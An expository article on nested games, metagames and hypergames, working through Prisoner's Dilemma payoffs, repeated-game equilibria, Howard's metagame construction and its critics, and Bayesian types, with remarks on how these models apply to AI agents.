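# Nested games and meta-games as models of strategic interaction among AI systems

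## What a game, a repeated game and a level above a game are

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A nested game, or meta-game, adds one or more levels above an ordinary game, which is then called the base game. The base game still determines the payoffs. At the higher levels, players make other choices, such as a rule for reacting to each other's rules, or which agent will play the base game.

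Economists and mathematicians built most of these models to describe people, firms and governments, but some fit software better. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that an AI agent may meet a copy of itself, read another agent's source code, or simulate another agent before dealing with it. Human players can seldom do any of these things, so traditional game theorists had little reason to study these cases.

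### One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma

All the worked examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma with the following payoffs as the base game. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. "Cooperate" means only making the move that helps the other player, so two pricing algorithms that cooperate may be colluding against their customers.

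A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. In a single round, it is just an action or a probability for each action. One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Defection strictly dominates cooperation here because it yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. This argument requires no knowledge of the other player, so even a perfect forecast of the other's move gives no reason to cooperate in a single round.

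A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperation lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium therefore gives each player 1, though each would get 3 if both cooperated.

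Players can fall into this kind of trap even when their aims are not sharply opposed. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly supply a service whose overall quality equals the quality of the worse half. Both agents want nearly what their users want, since each cares about overall quality, but each also gets a small bonus for supplying the lower half. At any shared level of quality above zero, either agent gains by lowering its own quality by one step, and the only equilibrium is quality zero.

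Language models play the single round roughly as the theory predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four such dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different numbers. Both large and small models defected throughout, with or without extended reasoning.

### Repetition

The usual explanation for cooperation is that people meet again. In a repeated game, the players play the base game many times and remember earlier rounds, so a strategy specifies a move for every possible history. A player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each round, with each round counting $\delta$ times as much as the one before it, where the discount factor $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. We can also treat $\delta$ as the probability that another round follows, in which case the game lasts two rounds on average when $\delta = 1/2$ and three when $\delta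 = 2/3$.

Suppose both players follow a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating earns $3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = 3/(1-\delta)$. A player who defects now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $3 \ge 5 - 4\delta$, or $\delta \ge 1/2$. No cleverer punishment lowers this bound. A player can always secure 1 per round by defecting, so permanent defection is already the worst that the other side can inflict.

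Tit-for-tat is gentler. A player who follows it cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other's previous move. Against such a player, only one's own last move carries over between rounds, so there are few departures to check. Defecting for ever yields the same sum as before and brings no gain if $\delta \ge 1/2$. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation is more tempting. It yields 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, and later rounds are unchanged. This departure brings no gain only if $3 + 3\delta \ge 5$, or $\delta \ge 2/3$, so the milder punishment requires more patient players. Alternating between defection and cooperation for ever leads to the same condition.

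As Conitzer and Oesterheld note, the tit-for-tat equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, meaning that the strategies do not remain best replies after every possible history. Suppose one player defects by accident. If the other retaliates, as tit-for-tat requires, the two fall into a cycle in which the retaliator earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth $5/(1-\delta^2)$. If it overlooks the defection, it earns $3/(1-\delta)$, which is more whenever $\delta$ exceeds 2/3. So for nearly every discount factor at which tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, a player would rather not carry out the punishment that supports it. Grim trigger avoids this problem because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round, but a single mistake then ends cooperation for good. Mistakes also lower payoffs under tit-for-tat. If each move has any fixed chance of going wrong, however small, the long-run average between two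 tit-for-tat players falls to 2.25, the same as for two players who choose each move by coin toss.

For repetition to sustain cooperation, the players must also be uncertain when the game will end. If both know that round 100 is the last, they will defect in it, since nothing follows. Then nothing they do in round 99 can affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. It relies on demanding assumptions about what the players know of each other's rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people in long games of known length mostly behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except near the end.

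### The folk theorem and the problem it leaves

Patient players can sustain many outcomes besides full cooperation. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, describes these outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state the classical version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If the players can produce average payoffs that give each of them more than the minimum the others can hold it to, and they discount the future little enough, then some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game has those payoffs. In the proof, everyone plays the pattern that produces the payoffs, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its minimum from then on. A sufficiently patient player would lose more from this endless punishment than it gained by departing. Fudenberg and Maskin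 also proved that in two-player games the result still holds under the stricter requirement that the punishments be worth carrying out.

In the common Prisoner's Dilemma the minimum is 1, so the theorem allows a wide range of outcomes. One player can average nearly 4⅓ while the other averages barely more than 1. Suppose Ann and Bob both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Ann defects and Bob cooperates. If either departs from this pattern, both defect from then on. Ann averages about 4 and Bob about 1.5, and with a discount factor of 0.85 neither gains by departing. Bob is exploited, but he still does better than the 1 he would average under permanent defection. They could also take turns exploiting each other, which averages 2.5 each over a long game and is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 1/4.

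That abundance is a serious weakness if the aim is to predict or design behaviour. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may pick an equilibrium slightly better for itself, and that the resulting combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. In the example above, this happens if Ann follows her lopsided pattern while Bob plays grim trigger and expects full cooperation, since each strategy belongs to a different equilibrium. Ann's first scheduled defection, in round two, makes Bob defect from round three on. Ann still cooperates in round three, sees Bob depart from her pattern, and defects from then on, so both earn 1 from the fourth round on.

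*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a work on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, lists equilibrium selection among its open problems. It does give an answer for games with two players and two actions each, where learners who adjust independently and with some noise settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose action pays better against an opponent equally likely to take either action. This affects cooperation in the repeated game. If the players can choose only between grim trigger and permanent defection, grim trigger earns an average per round of 3 against itself and $\delta$ against permanent defection, while permanent defection earns $5 - 4\delta$ against grim trigger and 1 against itself. Against an opponent equally likely to use either strategy, grim trigger does better only if $3 + \delta > 6 - 4\delta$, so $\delta > 3/5$. When $\delta$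 is between 1/2 and 3/5, cooperation is an equilibrium, but noisy learners would be expected to end up defecting.

### Four things called a level

Writers use "meta-game", "higher-order" and "level" for at least four different additions to a base game.

In a level above a game, a player can respond to the other player's strategy instead of its move. This is the idea behind Howard's metagames of the 1960s, in which a strategy is a rule for responding to other strategies. For example, two companies' purchasing agents might publish their negotiating policies before they deal with each other. One agent's policy could be to offer a fair price only to agents whose policy is to offer a fair price back.

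The level may also lie in what the players believe. A higher-order belief is a belief about another player's beliefs, including that player's beliefs about one's own. For example, a delivery robot might wait at a narrow doorway because it predicts that the robot opposite has mistaken it for an older model that always gives way, and will therefore go first. Its decision depends on what it thinks the other robot believes, and either robot could be wrong.

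Some models treat a whole episode of play as a single move in a larger game. In this larger game, called the learning meta-game, what the players have learned changes from one move to the next. Two pricing agents might compete through a thousand sales each day and retrain every night on the day's results. An agent is playing the larger game if it gives up profit today so that its retrained rival will price less aggressively tomorrow.

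Finally, the decision above the base game may be who plays it. In a deployment game, developers or users choose the agents, and the agents choose the actions. For example, a landlord and a tenant might each pick a language model to negotiate a lease. The tenant's best choice between a stubborn model and an accommodating one can depend on the landlord's choice.

A single situation may involve several of these at once. A developer who deploys a program that inspects its opponent's policy has chosen who plays and has also made the player respond to strategies. The two choices rest on different assumptions, so an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

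### Two tests for an added level

Two questions apply to every model in the following sections. Does the added level change the predicted outcome, or does it only redescribe a longer game? Does a real AI system have the information or commitment power that the level requires?

The number of levels a game appears to have is not a reliable sign of whether its outcome changes. In some proofs of the folk theorem, players punish an offender, punish anyone who fails to punish the offender, and so on without end. Fudenberg and Maskin describe these apparent levels within an ordinary repeated game, where each further punishment is something the players do in later rounds.

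Adding conditional plans can also leave the outcome unchanged. If one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma moves second, after seeing the other's move, that player has four plans instead of two actions, including "copy what the other did". But once the first mover has cooperated, defecting still yields 5 rather than 3, so the first mover expects defection and defects as well. In Howard's construction, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium only with a further layer, in which one player's rule responds to the other's conditional plan.

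The same model can fail this test under one arrangement and pass it under another. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study AI providers that each instruct a large population of clients, who then meet at random to play a base game. If each provider advises clients on only one side of the interaction, the equilibria among providers produce exactly the equilibrium outcomes of the base game, so the upper level adds nothing. The result changes if one provider instructs 90 per cent of the clients on each side and a rival instructs the rest. With the common payoffs, the large provider does best by telling all its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other and average 2.7, against 1 if it told them all to defect. The rival's clients defect and average 4.6. This is the only equilibrium, and 81 per cent of meetings end in mutual cooperation without any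 repetition. When the providers' game is repeated, Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem for it as well, so the surplus of equilibria reappears at the upper level.

Even a plain repeated game assumes that each player meets the same partner again and recognises it, which may not hold for real AI systems. Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition produces cooperation among language models, but that this cooperation falls drastically when partners vary. In their test of varying partners, the models had access to their new partners' past interactions.

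Levels that involve responding to strategies also require the other player's strategy to be visible and binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a conditional strategy is only an intention, it is unclear why anyone would expect a player to keep it once the player would benefit from breaking it. A program can address this problem better than a person can, provided nobody can change the program after the other side inspects it and before it acts.

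In practice, agents have only partial access to each other, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out. They may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its weights, or know only that it comes from the same model family. In the paper's framework, each program receives a belief about its opponent's program. If that belief always identifies the program exactly, players can base their actions on each other's code. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, each player in effect just chooses an action in the base game. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, which fall between these extremes, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable.

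A deployment game assumes that people can tell which agent serves them well, and Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In this pilot, Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees, and the company secretly varied whether a stronger or a weaker model represented each person. Sellers with the stronger model got an average of $2.68 more for the same item, when the median price was $12. But of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one.

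## Howard's metagames and the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1966 to 1976

Nigel Howard first published his theory of metagames, in which players respond to each other's strategies, in 1966. He wanted to rebuild game theory so that people in real conflicts could use it to resolve them while they were still going on. Game theorists usually assign numbers to how much each side values each outcome. Hardly anyone in a strike or a war could supply those numbers, so Howard asked only for a ranking. He also thought the usual idea of rationality was at fault. In *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), he identified three breakdowns of rationality and proved several theorems about them, including one to the effect that "to be rational in two-person games is usually to be a sucker". Analysts built tentative metagame models of the Vietnam War, the Arab-Israeli conflict and a New York school strike.

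In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Howard left the payoffs and the players' self-interest as they were. He enlarged the set of things they could choose.

### Ann responds to Bob's action

Suppose Ann (A) and Bob (B) play a base game $G$. In the first-level metagame, one player chooses "in knowledge of the other players' strategies" (Howard 1974, *'General' Metagames*). If Ann is that player, Howard calls the metagame $AG$. Bob still picks an action, c for cooperate or d for defect, while Ann picks a rule that gives her an action for each of his.

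Ille (2013), in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*, writes out the step for any number of players. We replace the strategies of player $k$ with all the functions $f$ from the other players' strategies to $k$'s own. Then we turn each combination back into an outcome of the game one level down by working out what $f$ would do:

$$(f,\; s_{-k}) \;\longmapsto\; (f(s_{-k}),\; s_{-k}).$$

Here $s_{-k}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except $k$. The payoffs carry over unchanged.

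Ann has two possible actions for each of Bob's two, so she has four rules: always cooperate, match Bob's action, do the opposite, and always defect. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Ann's rule | Bob: c | Bob: d |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Match | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Opposite | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |
| Always defect | 5, 0 | **1, 1** |

Defection no longer dominates cooperation for Bob, because he does better by cooperating if Ann matches. But Ann has no good reason to match, because always defecting weakly dominates her other three rules, meaning it never does worse than any of them and sometimes does better. Bob can work this out, so he defects.

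The only pure equilibrium is the cell in bold. Randomising does not change the result. Ann could match with a probability of up to 1/3 and otherwise always defect, but Bob would still defect, so she would too.

If Bob knew nothing about Ann's intentions, he would also defect. Marinoff, in *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1992), considers a player who treats all four rules as equally likely. With the common payoffs, Bob would then average 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

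### Bob responds to Ann's rule

At the second level, Bob knows Ann's rule when he chooses. Howard calls this metagame $BAG$, putting the last player to gain a response on the left. A reply for Bob assigns c or d to each of Ann's four rules, so he has $2^4 = 16$ replies. We write each reply as four letters, in the order of the rules in the table above. For example, d,c,d,d means that Bob defects if Ann always cooperates, cooperates if she matches, and defects if she does the opposite or always defects.

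To fill in a cell, we apply Bob's reply first and Ann's rule second. Suppose Ann matches and Bob uses d,c,d,d. His reply to matching is c, so Ann also plays c and both get 3. If she switches to doing the opposite, his reply is d, so she plays c and gets 0 while he gets 5.

| Bob's reply | Ann: always cooperate | Ann: match | Ann: opposite | Ann: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c,c,c,c | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
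| c,c,c,d | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| c,c,d,c | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| c,c,d,d | 3, 3 | **3, 3** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| c,d,c,c | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| c,d,c,d | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| c,d,d,c | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| c,d,d,d | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| d,c,c,c | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| d,c,c,d | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| d,c,d,c | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
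| d,c,d,d | 0, 5 | **3, 3** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| d,d,c,c | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| d,d,c,d | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| d,d,d,c | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| d,d,d,d | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | **1, 1** |

Each cell again lists Ann's payoff first. The cells in bold are the only pure equilibria, as we can confirm by checking Ann's rules one at a time.

If Ann always cooperates or always does the opposite of what Bob does, Bob's best reply is to defect. Ann then gets 0, but she could get at least 1 by always defecting, so neither column contains an equilibrium.

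If she matches Bob's move, his best reply is to cooperate, and both get 3. She will keep matching only if no other rule would earn her 5, so Bob must answer both "opposite" and "always defect" with d. His answer to "always cooperate" does not matter, since she cannot get more than 3 with that rule. This gives two equilibria, in which Bob plays c,c,d,d or d,c,d,d.

If she always defects, he defects too. She will stay with that rule only if every other rule would also earn her 1 or less, which requires him to defect against every rule (d,d,d,d).

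Howard's own application to the Vietnam War has the same structure. *The Cybernetics of nonzero sum games* (Bell, 1972) quotes him as requiring one side to follow tit-for-tat and the other to hold back against tit-for-tat, but escalate against an opponent that always escalates or does the reverse of tit-for-tat. The quoted passage does not cover an opponent that never escalates, which is the only case where Bob's strategies c,c,d,d and d,c,d,d differ.

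One reason to expect Bob to choose d,c,d,d is that it earns him the most he can get against each of Ann's four rules (5, 3, 5 and 1). Each of the other fifteen replies does worse against at least one rule and better against none, so d,c,d,d is weakly dominant by the standard definition. Marinoff denies this and introduces the term "set-theoretic dominance", but the rest of his argument works under either name. Against d,c,d,d, Ann's rules earn her 0, 3, 0 and 1, so if she expects that reply, she matches, and both players cooperate out of self-interest.

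Ann needs that expectation, because if she thought all sixteen replies were equally likely, her expected payoff would be 3 from always defecting and only 2 from matching.

Bob replies by cooperating only if Ann has committed to matching his move, and he exploits her if she cooperates unconditionally. Later writers called this a metathreat, a commitment to punish a player for failing to make a required lower-level commitment.

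### Further levels

Ann could now respond to Bob's sixteen replies, which would give her $4^{16}$ strategies, or about 4.3 billion. According to Bell, Howard proved that further levels introduce no new equilibria once each player has gained a response, so two levels are enough for two players.

We can check this for the Prisoner's Dilemma as follows. First, equilibrium outcomes don't disappear when a level is added. If the player who gains the new level ignores the extra information and plays as before, neither player gains a profitable change, so the outcome is still an equilibrium. The pair of "always defect" and d,d,d,d is the first-level equilibrium carried up in this way. Second, at every level each player has a strategy that amounts to defecting whatever happens, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1. No equilibrium can therefore leave a player with 0, which rules out the two outcomes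 in which only one player defects. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain, and both are already equilibrium outcomes at the second level.

For games in general, Howard's 1971 book contains a "Characterization Theorem" that makes it unnecessary to build the metagames at all. Ille sets it out as three tests of whether an outcome is stable for a given player, each easier to pass than the one before:

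- The player is already making its best reply.
- The others have some fixed choice that would leave the player no better off than it is now, whatever it did.
- Whatever the player did, the others would have some choice that left it no better off than now, though they might need a different one each time.

Mutual cooperation fails the strictest test, since either player could get 5 by defecting. It passes the other two because the other player can hold a defector to at most 1 by also defecting. When only one player defects, the outcome fails all three tests for the cooperator, who gets 0 and could guarantee more by defecting.

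The middle test is close to the folk theorem's condition on each player's minimum payoff. Howard's second level can sustain in a single round some of the outcomes that patient players can sustain in a repeated game, though not averages over several outcomes. Punishment in the metagame comes within the same round, so the players do not need to be patient, but they must be able to respond to each other's rules.

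Howard later extended the construction to what he called general metagames. The second-level result described so far is about a metagame with a particular order of players, $BAG$ or its mirror image $ABG$. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames*, shows that cooperation is an equilibrium of the "full full metagame", whose name singles out neither player. He also characterises this metagame's equilibria, for base games in general, as the "symmetric equilibria" of the base game. That phrase must have a technical meaning, because mutual cooperation is not an ordinary equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It probably refers to outcomes that pass the middle test for every player, which here are again mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

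Howard described this solution as "descriptive, not normative". He put the word "solution" in quotation marks in the title of the 1975 working paper that preceded the article.

### Whether the metagame is still the Prisoner's Dilemma

Critics objected early on that Howard had solved a different game, because the base game gives each prisoner only two choices and no conditional strategies. Bell reports a sometimes impolite three-way dispute between Howard, a critic named Harris and Anatol Rapoport, a leading researcher on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Harris argued that conditional strategies change the nature of the game and use the referee, here the district attorney, in a way the rules forbid. Rapoport answered that a referee always has to translate strategies into moves, so the metagame doesn't give the referee a new job.

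Bell sides with Harris and imagines the interrogation. The district attorney asks the first prisoner whether he confesses. He replies that he does, unless the second prisoner says he will confess if and only if the first does. The attorney then asks the second prisoner, who gives exactly that answer. Bell doubts that an attorney would accept either statement.

Harris and Bell have the stronger argument. A chess player could give an umpire a complete strategy, with a reply to every possible move, and the umpire could carry it out within the rules of chess because each player sees the other's moves as they happen. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player sees the other's choice before choosing. A referee who carries out "match" for Ann has to use information about Bob's choice that she cannot have under the rules. The metagame therefore does not refute the dominance argument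 for the base game.

A related worry is that nobody can respond to a response before it exists. If both players used rules about each other's actions at the same time, this would be a real contradiction. Ann might match while Bob did the opposite, and no pair of actions would satisfy both rules. Howard's recursion avoids this because the players gain their responses in turn. We can also read the second-level matrix as an ordinary game with three steps:

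1. Ann publishes a rule that she cannot revoke.
2. Bob reads it and chooses c or d.
3. Ann's rule determines her action from his.

Everything in this game happens in order. Bob's plan is d,c,d,d, which means he cooperates if Ann's rule is to match and defects if it is anything else, so Ann publishes "match" and both get 3. The equilibrium with d,d,d,d is not subgame-perfect, because it depends on Bob's threat to defect even against "match", which would lower his payoff by 2 if he had to carry it out.

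On this reading, cooperation requires that Bob can see Ann's rule, that the rule can take account of his action, and that Ann cannot change it after he has cooperated. Two suspects in separate cells meet none of these conditions, but computer programs that can read each other's source code could meet all three. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, J. V. Howard (1988) points out that a program fast enough to forecast its opponent's move and copy it would be using one of Nigel Howard's first-level strategies.

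Bell also complains that the metagame turns a symmetrical game into an asymmetrical one. Both players get 3 at the cooperative equilibria, but their positions differ if somebody makes a mistake. Suppose Bob uses d,c,d,d. If Ann mistakenly always cooperates, she gets 0 and he gets 5. If Bob mistakenly defects against "match", both drop to 1. Bell would therefore rather choose from the sixteen replies than from the four rules. The difference arises because Ann has to bind herself and Bob does not, as the three-step version shows. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium whichever player takes each role, but somebody has to decide who takes which. Howard's account of the Vietnam War left open which side should adopt which policy. Bell thought that, in a real negotiation, the two sides might see this question as going "to the heart of the problem".

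### The temptation to exploit the argument

Mike Robinson's *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma* (1975) raises a different objection, which applies even if both players accept Howard's reasoning. Robinson argues that if one player convinces the other to cooperate, by metagames or in any other way, the persuader then does better by defecting. Each player must therefore also choose between acting on the argument and exploiting it. Robinson holds that this higher-order game has the same structure as the base game, so mutual defection is again the equilibrium.

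This is consistent with the finding that cooperation survives at every further level, because that finding applies within Howard's metagame, where Ann cannot defect while her rule is to match. To defect, she would have to adopt another rule, and Bob's reply to that rule would be to defect. Robinson's player keeps the announced rule in public but breaks it when choosing a move. If rules are binding, players cannot do this and the objection fails. But if a metagame is only a way for two people to think before a single round, they can always break their rules, and Robinson is right.

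Marinoff weakens the construction in this way. He counts a player as playing a metagame even if that player only guesses the other's strategy, and he defines "match" as doing what one expects the other to do. Bob's choice then no longer depends on Ann's actual rule, and if she expects him to cooperate, she gains by defecting. Marinoff accepts this, writing that the metagame argument may convince one prisoner to cooperate and equally well convince the other to exploit him, or tempt both to defect.

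Marinoff also proposed an experiment to test whether the metagame argument promotes cooperation. A researcher would put 600 strangers into 300 anonymous pairs, divide the pairs into three equal groups, and have every pair play the dilemma twice. Everyone would hear a lecture on the dilemma beforehand. One group would also learn about the metagame solution before the first game, another only between the two games, and the third not at all. If the argument does promote cooperation, the informed pairs should cooperate more often. He did not run the experiment and knew of nobody who had.

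### Rapoport's support and the evidence on behaviour

Rapoport was the theory's most prominent supporter. In 1966 he had argued for cooperating in a single round on different grounds, that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each should choose as if choosing for both. According to J. V. Howard, Rapoport did not press this argument strongly and later supported Nigel Howard's analysis. Rapoport presented that analysis to a wide readership in "Escape from Paradox" (*Scientific American*, July 1967). According to Marinoff, his main point was that the second-level metagame reconciles individual rationality, in which each player considers their own payoff, with collective rationality, in which each considers what is best for both if both choose alike.

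Rapoport cautioned, however, that somebody still had to translate the result into a social context. Marinoff thinks he wanted more than a new laboratory experiment. Bell reports, at third hand through Harris, that Rapoport privately thought the theory would be most valuable in negotiations between parties who do not trust each other. Such parties can tell each other their policies, which two isolated prisoners cannot, but they still have to make those policies believable. Bell regarded this as the overwhelming difficulty, and it does not arise in the original dilemma because each prisoner simply acts.

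Other game theorists also disputed the mathematics. John Harsanyi (1973) reviewed *Paradoxes of Rationality* in the *American Political Science Review*, and Howard (1973) replied in *Comment on a mathematical error in a review by Harsanyi*.

Howard claimed that his theory was descriptive, but it had little support as an account of how people actually behave. Bell, who was promoting his own rival solution, saw no clear evidence that the theory described anything. It also fit poorly with the experiments he reviewed, in which people played the dilemma repeatedly. Over roughly the first 40 rounds, players almost never settled on pure cooperation or pure defection, and how often they cooperated depended on the size of the payoffs. But Howard's equilibria depend only on how the players rank the outcomes, so they are the same for every Prisoner's Dilemma.

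Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel extended Howard's approach in the 1980s as conflict analysis and dealt with part of the credibility problem. In their version, as Ille describes it, a sanction counts only if the player who imposes it gains immediately. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes this stricter test. If Ann defects, Bob raises his payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too, and Ann ends up with 1 instead of 3.

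The test still assumes that Bob can react. In a true single round he can't, so Ann needs another reason to consider his reaction. Ille offers two. Ann may believe that Bob can foresee her choice and that he thinks she can foresee his, or she may mistake the single round for part of a longer game.

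## Players who reason about the games others think they are playing, 1967 to 2026

In Ille's account, Ann may cooperate because of what she thinks Bob thinks about her. Such beliefs can form an endless chain, with each further link counting as a level. These levels are beliefs, so they can be wrong, and unlike Howard's levels they do not require either player to see the other's strategy.

Economists found the same chain in games whose players do not know each other's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, gave the example of two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Firm 1 has to guess firm 2's costs. It also has to guess what firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, since that belief affects firm 2's price, then what firm 2 believes about firm 1's guess of firm 2's costs, and so on. In a market of ten firms,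 each would need 9 expectations of the first order, 81 of the second and 729 of the third. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of such games.

### Types

Harsanyi modeled uncertainty about the rules of a game by imagining a lottery before it starts. The lottery gives each player a type, which consists of the player's own payoffs and information about the others. All the players know the odds, but each sees only their own draw. Uncertainty about the rules then becomes uncertainty about a chance move, as in a card game, and game theorists already knew how to analyze that.

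Suppose a contract may contain a penalty of 3 for anyone who defects alone. Without the penalty, Ann and Bob play the usual Prisoner's Dilemma. With it, a lone defector gets 2 instead of 5:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Ann defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if both turn up. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and a player should cooperate if the other is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate.

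Now let the lottery leave out the penalty with probability $q$, and let only Ann see the result. She has two types and Bob has one. Without the penalty she defects. With it she cooperates, provided she expects Bob to cooperate. Bob then gets $3(1-q)$ on average from cooperating and $2(1-q)+q$ from defecting, so he cooperates if $q \le 1/2$. (There is also an equilibrium in which everyone always defects.)

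Ann's type determines her beliefs at every order. If she has seen the penalty, she is certain that it applies, that Bob assigns probability $q$ to there being no penalty, and that Bob knows she knows whether it applies. This chain of beliefs is infinite, but we don't have to write it down, because we can work out each further belief from the two players' short lists of types.

It was not obvious that types could capture every possible chain. For two players, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a hierarchy of beliefs as an infinite sequence $(p^1, p^2, p^3, \dots)$. Here $p^1$ is a probability distribution over whatever the player is unsure about, $p^2$ is a distribution over that and the other player's $p^1$, and so on. The sequence is coherent if each distribution agrees with the earlier ones wherever they overlap. Mertens and Zamir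 (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, proved that the construction closes. If $X$ is the set of things the players are unsure about, and $T_A$ and $T_B$ are their sets of types, then

$$T_A \cong \Delta(X \times T_B),$$

which means that each of Ann's types corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over the facts and Bob's types. We might expect to need yet another layer for Ann's beliefs about Bob's entire infinite chain. But her own chain already contains her beliefs about each part of his, so the extra layer adds nothing, much as adding one item to an infinite list leaves an infinite list.

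Mertens and Zamir also showed that a game with finitely many states can approximate any such game. Their proof relied on topological assumptions about the spaces of beliefs. Heifetz and Samet's *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (1996) proved that a space containing all possible types exists even without those assumptions, although some coherent hierarchies then correspond to no type.

In the penalty example, Ann and Bob agree on $q$ before either learns anything. This shared starting belief is a common prior, which Harsanyi called the "basic probability distribution". It implies that players' beliefs differ only because their information differs. Economists usually also assume that the set-up is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science's *Bayesian Games* calls common knowledge of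 the game's data "too strong and often implausible". Harsanyi's models, now known as Bayesian games, relax this assumption. Bob need not know whether the penalty applies, but he still has to know which types are possible and, in the usual version, the odds of each.

### Hypergames

Peter Bennett dropped the shared lottery in 1977. In his hypergames, each player has a private version of the game, which may leave out a player or an action, or get somebody's preferences wrong. In early applications to real past conflicts, Bennett and a colleague analysed the fall of France in 1940 as a case in which one side had an option the other did not recognise, and Giesen and Bennett (1979), in *Aristotle's fallacy*, studied misperception in the oil shipping business.

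Later writers sorted hypergames into levels. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, define them as follows:

- **Level 0:** everyone sees the same game, so this is an ordinary game.
- **Level 1:** players see different games, but each thinks their own version is the only one.
- **Level 2:** at least one player knows that others may see a different game, so we need a game for what Ann thinks Bob sees.
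- **Level 3:** players also have beliefs about what others think they see, such as Ann's view of Bob's view of her game.

Fully describing two players takes two games at level 1, four at level 2 and eight at level 3. Fully describing ten players at level 3 takes a thousand games.

Now suppose the penalty has lapsed. Ann knows this and sees a Prisoner's Dilemma, while Bob thinks the penalty still applies and sees a stag hunt.

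| Level | Beliefs | Ann | Bob | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bob also knows that the penalty has lapsed | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |
| 1 | Each thinks the other sees the same game | Defects | Either | 5, 0 or 1, 1 |
| 2 | Ann knows what Bob sees | Defects | Either | 5, 0 or 1, 1 |
| 2 | Bob knows what Ann sees | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Bob thinks Ann sees a stag hunt, but that she thinks he sees a Prisoner's Dilemma | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |

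At level 1, Bob's choice depends on which equilibrium of the stag hunt he expects. If he trusts Ann, he gets 0 and concludes that she is irrational, because as far as he knows she has just given up a payoff of 3 for one of 2. A rational choice can look irrational to someone who sees a different game, and Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in *Hypergame Theory*, regard this kind of mistake as one of the main things the theory explains.

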